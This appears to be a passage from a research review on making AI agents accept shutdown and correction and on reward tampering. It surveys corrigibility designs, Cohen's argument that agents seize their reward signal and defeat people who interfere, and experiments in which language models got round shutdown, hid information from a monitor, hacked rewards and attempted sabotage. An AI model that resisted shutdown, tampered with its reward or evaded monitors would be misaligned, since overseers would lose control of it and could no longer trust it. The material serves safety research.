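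*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) studies compensation for agents that switch from one reward to another. With exact compensation, the agent pursues the old reward perfectly until the switch, but it would be willing to delete itself and hand over to a new agent that pursues the old reward forever. Leaving the agent a small share, ε, of what it will earn under the new reward fixes this. If ε is 0.01 and the new reward is worth 50 points, the agent will give up as much as 0.5 points of current reward to protect the switch. But it will also neglect its current job to prepare for the next one, giving up as much as 0.5 points of current reward to do so.

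In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a different repair, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls causal indifference. The agent plans both for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed, but treats the odds of each as beyond its control. If the two cases are weighted equally, the obedient helper scores 9.99 + 1 and the disobedient one 10 − 1,000, so the robot builds the obedient one. Carey and Everitt point out that the agent still has no reason to keep people properly informed, so people may not know when to press the button.

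Interruptions can also distort what an agent learns. If the owner keeps stopping the robot in the hall, it may learn to avoid the hall. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that this depends on the learning rule. Q-learning values an action by the best option available afterwards, so the estimate doesn't change if the owner forces a worse one. Another rule, Sarsa, uses the next action taken. If the robot would have chosen an action worth 10 and the owner forces one worth 2, Sarsa needs a correction that adds back the 8 points, discounted and multiplied by the learning rate. Hudson notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) that this approach works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and its shutdown signals.

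### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) explains why an ordinary agent is unlikely to leave its shutdown button alone. Thorstad (2026) summarises the main theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent can press the button, leave it alone or prevent a press. Under six assumptions, it will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and it will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to get with one.

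Thornley therefore proposes agents that have no preference between trajectories (complete runs) of different lengths. This lack of preference, which decision theorists call incompleteness, differs from indifference. If the robot were indifferent between washing three cups in a one-hour run and three in a two-hour run, adding a fourth cup to either run would make it prefer that run. Thornley's agent would still have no preference between the two, although it would always choose four cups over three in runs of the same length.

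In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley argues that an agent like this, under some further conditions, ignores how its actions change the probability of a short or long run. Suppose the effort of blocking the shutdown button would lose the agent 1 point in either a short or a long run. An ordinary agent might accept that loss for a better chance of a long run, but Thornley's agent considers only the loss, so it leaves the button alone.

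To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. The agent plays a series of short episodes without knowing what it did in earlier ones. In simplified form, each episode earns

λⁿ × (coins collected / most coins available in a run of that length),

where n is the number of earlier episodes with the same length and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by the most coins available stops long runs from earning more just because they are long. Suppose there are two lengths, two episodes and a λ of 0.5. An agent that collects every coin it can but always chooses the same length earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it picks a length at random, it repeats itself half the time and earns 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 on average. The best policy is therefore to choose lengths at random and collect as many coins as possible in each.

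Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), using small grids with coins and a button that delays shutdown. The trained agents were close to the best possible at collecting coins and at choosing evenly among lengths. This shows that agents can learn the pattern from the reward in simple worlds, where the designer knows every possible length and the most coins available in each. It is weaker evidence that a capable agent would leave a real off switch alone.

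Hudson objects that ignoring the odds gives too much influence to very unlikely events, such as the owner stopping the robot at noon when there is only a 1% chance of that.

| Plan | Runs all day | Stopped at noon | True average | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 7.97 | 6.5 |

A robot that weighs the two lengths equally chooses plan B, although plan A is almost always better. According to Hudson, such distortions can greatly reduce performance or even cause incorrigible behaviour. Thorstad likewise argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

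Thorstad also questions how widely the theorem applies. One of its assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. But an agent's preferences may depend on what it is asked to do. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather keep something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. The designs below use this possibility by directly rewarding acceptance or deference.

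### Rewarding the agent for accepting changes

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an existing goal into one that accepts changes and shutdown. It has three parts:

1. The designer lets the agent refuse any change at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses changes and one that accepts them.
2. Both versions earn the long-run value, under the original goal, that the agent predicts for the action if it refuses changes.
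3. The accepting version earns a small bonus, δ.

In symbols, the reward for action a is

Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts changes, and Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses them.

The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent maximises only this immediate reward and gains nothing by staying on for later rewards. Its behaviour can still be far-sighted because the prediction Q covers the long run.

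Suppose a task is worth U = 10 to the robot, unplugging the off switch lowers its utility by 1, and the owner will say "stop" as soon as the task begins.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start the task, ignore "stop" | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch, ignore "stop" | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept "stop" | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Start the task, accept "stop" | 0 | 10 + δ |

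Under the original goal, the robot ignores the owner. If the designer removed the option to ignore "stop", the robot would unplug the switch, because unplugging is worth 9 and stopping is worth 0. Under the transformed goal, the robot starts the task and stops when told. It never finishes the task, but it has already earned 10 + δ for the choice.

This also removes the incentive to manage the news. An agent that values each action as if it would refuse the shutdown gains nothing from an arm that presses the button after tails, because the coin still lands tails half the time. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until a change arrives. The proof assumes that refusing changes has no value in itself under the original goal, and that the agent's goal doesn't affect how the world responds to it, except by making some changes less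 likely to go through. Disrupting the switch must also leave the agent worse off, since otherwise it would be indifferent between unplugging the switch and leaving it alone.

An extension covers agents that the robot builds. The robot can refuse changes to all its descendants without losing reward, and it loses a large amount of reward for building any that are incorrigible. The designer must be able to list the actions that would create such agents, which Hudson acknowledges is a simplification.

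Hudson tested the method on two small grids. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. Only one tile's signal was legitimate. Each tile had its own disabling button, and the agent was supposed to disable only the tile with the illegitimate signal. In the second grid, the agent picked ripe and unripe fruit, and picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually switched it to a policy that picked only ripe fruit.

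| Agent | Accepted legitimate shutdown | Accepted change, plenty of fruit | Accepted change, little fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 30% | 65% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 96% | 74% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 98% | 95% |

The first column covers runs in which both tiles started active. Because the signal came only 90% of the time, 89% is nearly a perfect score. As the theory predicts, the agents that couldn't refuse disabled the legitimate signal in 62.5% of these runs and avoided supervised fruit in the other grid. When no legitimate signal could arrive, the agent with the transformed goal always reached its destination, so it lost no performance.

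The tests used small networks with some preliminary training and did not require anyone to define what counts as a legitimate change in a complicated world. Hudson says the method still needs testing on language models.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with an impossibility result. It concerns environments with three features:

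- an "off" action, after which the reward is zero forever;
- a "rewire" action, which fixes every later reward at more than twice the highest ordinary one;
- catastrophic states that the written reward mistakenly scores above zero.

An agent that maximises a single discounted total avoids "off" whenever continuing is worth more than zero. It chooses "rewire" whenever it can, and it accepts a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every such environment. Nayebi's proof assumes a discount factor above zero, so it doesn't cover Hudson's transformed goal, which is also a single reward.

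Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty based on attainable utility preservation, which discourages closing off options.
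5. **The task:** a score between −B and B.

The agent maximises the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a weight from α₁ down to α₅. The weights must decrease in that order and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If B is 1 and c is 0.5, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. Waiting instead of acting without approval then gains 20 points on deference. It can lose at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, for a total of 19, so the agent always waits. This holds whatever the human and the agent know, and even if the human makes mistakes.

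This sum is also a single number, and the games in Nayebi's positive theorems have no "rewire" action. The theorems therefore show that the ranking works in those games, but not that separate objectives overcome the impossibility result.

A real system would have to learn the scores, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. In a single round, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

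C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C depends on how comfortably the weights meet the conditions. For the weights above, C is 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2, so if both errors are 0.002, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%. But the model error is the largest error in the total score on any possible history. A score that is accurate on average could still be far off on the few histories that an optimiser seeks out.

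The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. It requires the safety margins to outweigh everything that could happen later, and Nayebi says the weights alone can ensure this only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3 at best. The limit is actually below 1/10, because the four safety weights must add up to more than 4.5 times α₄. With a larger γ, the designer must limit the size of the rewards. The bound also multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, this factor is about 1.1 billion, so the bound is useless unless the errors are extremely small.

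An agent that always defers is also less useful. It asks for approval at every step, like the robot that Freedman and Gleave called practically useless. It does this even in cases like the File Deletion Game, where an assistant that can't share what it knows does better by sometimes acting without approval.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also argue for putting shutdown first. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 100 points and the task could be worth 150, the robot will disobey. They therefore rank obedience above any amount of task reward. Nayebi's weights have the same effect only because the task score can't exceed B.

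They also argue that safety requires uncertainty and incomplete preferences, though they mean the person's preferences, while Thornley's proposal makes the agent's preferences incomplete. Someone forced to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently each time. The robot then treats them as an unreliable judge and has less reason to defer, so people should be able to answer "I can't compare these". Their case for uncertainty applies to robots that defer only in order to serve a person's preferences better, so it doesn't show that Nayebi's agent, which earns points for deferring, needs uncertainty.

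### Simply telling the agent to comply

A clear instruction may sometimes be enough to make an agent accept correction. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three leading models of 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a separate test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

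Thorstad concludes that the evidence for dangerous resistance is still thin, which affects how much performance is worth giving up to prevent it. But none of the tasks involved serious harm, and a prompt that works in one test doesn't provide the guarantee that the formal designs are meant to provide.

### Somebody has to notice the mistake

None of these designs identifies the reward. They give the robot no information about what the papers on the desk are, so a robot that has adopted R1 will still favor shredding them. Nayebi's low-impact objective may make the robot's actions more acceptable, but all three designs are mainly meant to keep its mistakes correctable.

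Carey and Everitt work out what else has to be true for this to protect people. They give three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, and so do any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

An agent that meets all three conditions provably leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome would. Caution is necessary because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person would never switch it off. The conditions still allow some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, because the overall result would still be good.

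Carey and Everitt's own algorithm enforces the conditions, but it needs to know the human's utility function to check vigilance and caution. They acknowledge that a designer who knew that function would have little need for a corrigible agent. Hudson's transformation addresses only obedience, so whether vigilance and caution hold depends on the goal it transforms. Nayebi's agent waits and tells the truth, but the guarantee that it is beneficial assumes both vigilance and caution.

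Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible or beneficial without being both. Suppose the agent's action is worth −2 to the human, switching the agent off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A corrigible agent waits for approval, tells the truth and follows every instruction, but the human still ends up with −2. Another agent might disable its off switch and help the human without asking, which leaves the human no control over it.

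The same thing can happen at the desk. A robot with Nayebi's objectives might truthfully say that it wants to clear the papers, then wait for permission. If the owner agrees without looking at the papers, the robot shreds the manuscript.

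## Can an agent tell the goal from the reward signal?

A robot that learns from an owner who approves plans without checking them could conclude that it earns approval either by doing what the owner wants or by getting the owner to say yes. Both explanations usually predict the same approvals, but a robot that can influence what its owner sees would act very differently depending on which one it accepted.

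### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would face reward ambiguity even if its designers knew exactly what was good. In the paper's example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

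The agent's reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records, and both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Under the first, it should improve the world, and under the second, it should control what is in front of the camera. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, more data of the same kind will not change the odds the prior gave the two hypotheses.

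The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding up a card with a different number in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts that the reward will still match the box, and the camera hypothesis predicts that it will match the card. Because the reward comes through the camera, it matches the card, and the agent discards the box hypothesis. The test can't favor the box hypothesis, because a change to the box affects the reward only if the camera sees it.

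Whether the test is worth running depends on how long the agent expects to benefit from it. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 points per step, a card showing 1 would earn 1 point per step under the camera hypothesis, and the agent loses 1 point preparing the test. If the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely, it gains an average of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points per later step from testing, so the test is worth running if more than ten steps remain. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance, more than 500 steps must remain.

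### What the argument assumes

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the paper's six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
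4. Testing the hypotheses loses it little reward.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would let it take control of its reward for good.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions are enough to make the agent run the test and adopt the camera hypothesis. The other two make the outcome catastrophic. An agent that only held up a card would soon lose its reward, because people would remove the card or switch the agent off. To maximise its long-run reward, it would have to stop anyone from ever interfering, and it would keep spending energy on tiny improvements in its security. Cohen doubts that other advanced agents could guard against this, since they would accept the same offer of maximum reward forever.

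The assumption about bias is the most open to dispute, and Cohen says it holds in some settings but not others. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and could be tampered with, so the program would never test the second. But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job can represent the camera hypothesis with little extra effort.

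A designer might try to create the missing bias by holding up cards during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that the agent could then hypothesize that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is more complicated than the original camera hypothesis, so enough such exceptions might make it implausible, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether they do.

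### Agents that might escape

Cohen and colleagues examine five approaches that might avoid the problem, and Cohen explains their strengths and weaknesses in the interview.

Myopia, or caring only about rewards in the near future, makes an agent lose more from testing than it gains. In the example above, an agent that cared about only five more rewards would lose 1 point from the test and gain at most 0.5. However, a designer who limits the agent to an hour's reward must consider whether it could break the clock in an hour and a half. The safe horizon depends on how long breaking the clock would take, which may be much less time than taking over the world.

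Cohen prefers imitation learning. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did would be making an obvious error. But an imitator isn't built to do better than the people it copies. Quantilizers are meant to do better by choosing among the best-scoring things people do.

Quantilizers depend on an accurate model of people. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible model assigns a small probability to many actions that no one would take, because it can't rule them out. Suppose it gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, and the quantilizer keeps only the top trillionth of behaviour. The usual safety bound on the probability of choosing that plan is then 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹² = 1,000,000. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out, and the quantilizer could choose the plan every time. Cohen suggests an imitator that leaves such probability unassigned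 and requests more demonstrations instead.

Risk aversion can discourage an agent from testing whether its goal is the reward signal itself, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent expects any radically new action to turn out badly. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses this idea and calls a mentor when every option looks bad. A later system trains two neural networks against each other, one to find a policy with high reward and the other to find a model of the world that fits past data but gives that policy a low reward. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman.

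An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) agent has no reward signal to seize, but the demonstrations it learns from are ambiguous in a similar way. An agent that learns from recordings of a person might conclude that the person was trying to achieve something in the world. It might also conclude that the person was trying to get human-like actions entered into the agent's machine, which the agent could ensure by taking over the machine. Cohen considers this second reading somewhat less plausible than the camera hypothesis, but otherwise sees the same problem.

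### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Some designs fix what counts as the goal instead of leaving the agent to infer it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that imagines possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. Let θₜ be the reward function's settings at time t. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future states, so it can gain by changing the settings. The redesigned agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ) instead, so later changes to the settings can't directly raise its score.

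The agent could still have an incentive to protect its current reward settings, because they determine what it will do later. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that plan as if their goal will stay the same. In their example grid, the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. Stepping on certain tiles switches the settings, and visiting the user corrects them.

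| Agent | Best behaviour by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current settings, anticipates changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current settings, ignores future changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores future changes neither seeks nor resists correction. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the settings affect only the agent's own choices. The second assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the settings and decide whether to cooperate with the agent.

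Protecting the reward function doesn't protect its inputs. If the function scores camera images, the agent can still fool it by holding a card up to the camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its lens knows they are pictures, so it doesn't believe it has more diamonds and its reward doesn't rise. The proposal requires a reward function that can read the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Everitt and colleagues leave tests of these designs to future work.

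The same analysis is more favorable to IRL than Cohen's is. If a designer builds the agent to treat human data as evidence about a fixed, hidden reward, the agent gains nothing by corrupting the data, and its only incentive is to get more informative data. The designer must then specify how the data relate to the reward. The usual assumption that people choose well, with some mistakes, doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with. Cohen's agent has to work out for itself what its data refer to, which makes the second reading possible.

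### Judging one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) keep an agent from being rewarded for tampering. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The supervisor takes long-term consequences into account, and training updates the policy using only the rated action.

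Suppose the supervisor gives working a 1 and tampering a 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. An agent that gets ratings for the actions it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it draws the two actions separately and tampers half the time. Ratings of both actions rise by 5 on average, to 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working keeps its lead. More generally, if c is the amount added and k the rated action, the expected effect of tampering on the policy update is

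E[c] × E[∇ log π(k|s)] = 0.

The two averages separate because the agent draws the actions independently. The second average is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded its feedback, and the agent could move the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
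|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row is probably accidental, since moving the blocks gained that agent nothing. The detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from using approval and optimising only the next rating. An agent trained this way without decoupling tampered only when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples.

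These figures come from one method of updating the policy. With another, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. A network that had learned from the true rewards supplied the ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether people could give ratings that good. The proof also requires tampering to raise the ratings of all actions equally. If the household robot could persuade its owner to rate shredding in particular more highly, decoupling wouldn't remove its incentive to persuade them.

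### Shortening the agent's horizon

The boxed myopic agent design limits how much an agent can gain through its reward signal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent and operator exchange text, and the operator enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. Because the agent maximizes reward only within the current episode, any effect it has outside the room comes too late to increase that reward.

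The agent can still learn from all its past episodes. It sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for an entire episode. The probability of this depends on how much the agent expects to learn, and it falls towards zero. The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proves that the agent eventually learns that outside events can't affect its reward. The proof relies on an assumption that the paper also examines empirically.

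This agent may well adopt the camera hypothesis and flatter or manipulate its operator. Cohen calls that bad but not a disaster, because the agent has no reason to plan beyond the room. No computer could run the algorithm, because it has to consider models of the whole world. The agent's work is also useful only if the operator can understand it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon to a single step without giving up long-term plans. At each step, the agent maximises

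immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer must make the estimate without seeing how the action turns out. An agent that takes a step only to set up a later hack gets no credit for the hack's reward, and the overseer has no reason to approve of the step, even without recognising the hack.

One of the tests resembles the example of the box and the camera. In a grid world, an agent can push one block into place as intended, or obstruct a camera first and then score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits obstructing the camera with the later points. MONA doesn't, and the agent trained with it scored with one block. In another test, a language model reviewed loan applications. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, and a monitor checked the model's notes for mentions of it. The model learned to encode the nationality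 secretly under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

The third test is more like ordinary software work. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very simple tests, which were trivial to pass. Over ten runs of each method, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests that Farquhar and colleagues had held back.

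Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step hacking could return if the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The agent also can't learn a brilliant strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. For that reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

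### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Critics object that this account misdescribes what reward does. The interviewer on Hear This Idea raises an argument with Cohen from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which says that reward is a tool for adjusting the agent during training, not necessarily something the agent seeks. On this view, training is more like breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter than giving a dog treats, because the dogs don't have to know they are being selected or want to be.

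Training can also reinforce only what the agent does. If the agent never tampers with the camera during training, it is never rewarded for tampering. By the time it can tamper, it may have settled on other goals. If it wants a tidy house, for example, it has no reason to hold up a card to the camera. People are a partial precedent, since evolution selected them for leaving descendants, but few make that their goal.

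Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained agent may just want to win at chess. The argument doesn't apply to that agent because, in Cohen's terms, it has an enormous bias towards one hypothesis about its reward. But an agent that has to succeed in one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls the observation reward. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than people at obtaining reward without trying to. Evolution differs from training because it is slow and works only from lives that people actually live, whereas a training algorithm can also use imagined situations, including ones where an old habit stops working.

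The objection is strongest for systems that receive rewards only during training, because they have no reward signal to take control of once in use, and weaker for systems that keep learning what their users want while they work. In both cases, we can't tell from the argument about ideal agents which aims a particular training process produces.

### What trained models do

Language models offer some evidence, because developers often train them on tasks where an automatic check stands in for the real goal. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on more than a thousand harmless examples of satisfying a check without doing the task well. The models then exploited checks in new settings, preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when they could write their own reward function, wrote one that gave them high rewards. This behavior looks more like pursuit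 of the reward signal than a habit tied to particular tasks. But the models learned by copying examples, so the experiment doesn't show that training on rewards would produce the same result.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in training, including attempts at sabotage. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Much the same rewards and cheating therefore led to different dispositions, which supports the critics' view that a reward does not by itself determine which goals a model learns.

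Whether a model cheats doesn't show which goal it has learned. A model might cheat because its goal is a high score, because cheating became a habit in training, or because it misinterpreted the task. A model whose goal is a high score might also behave honestly when it predicts that someone would catch it cheating.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a situation where each predicts different behaviour, as with the card in the example of the box and the camera. For example, they could convince a model that nobody will score its work. If it cheats only for the score, it should stop, but if it cheats out of habit, it should continue.
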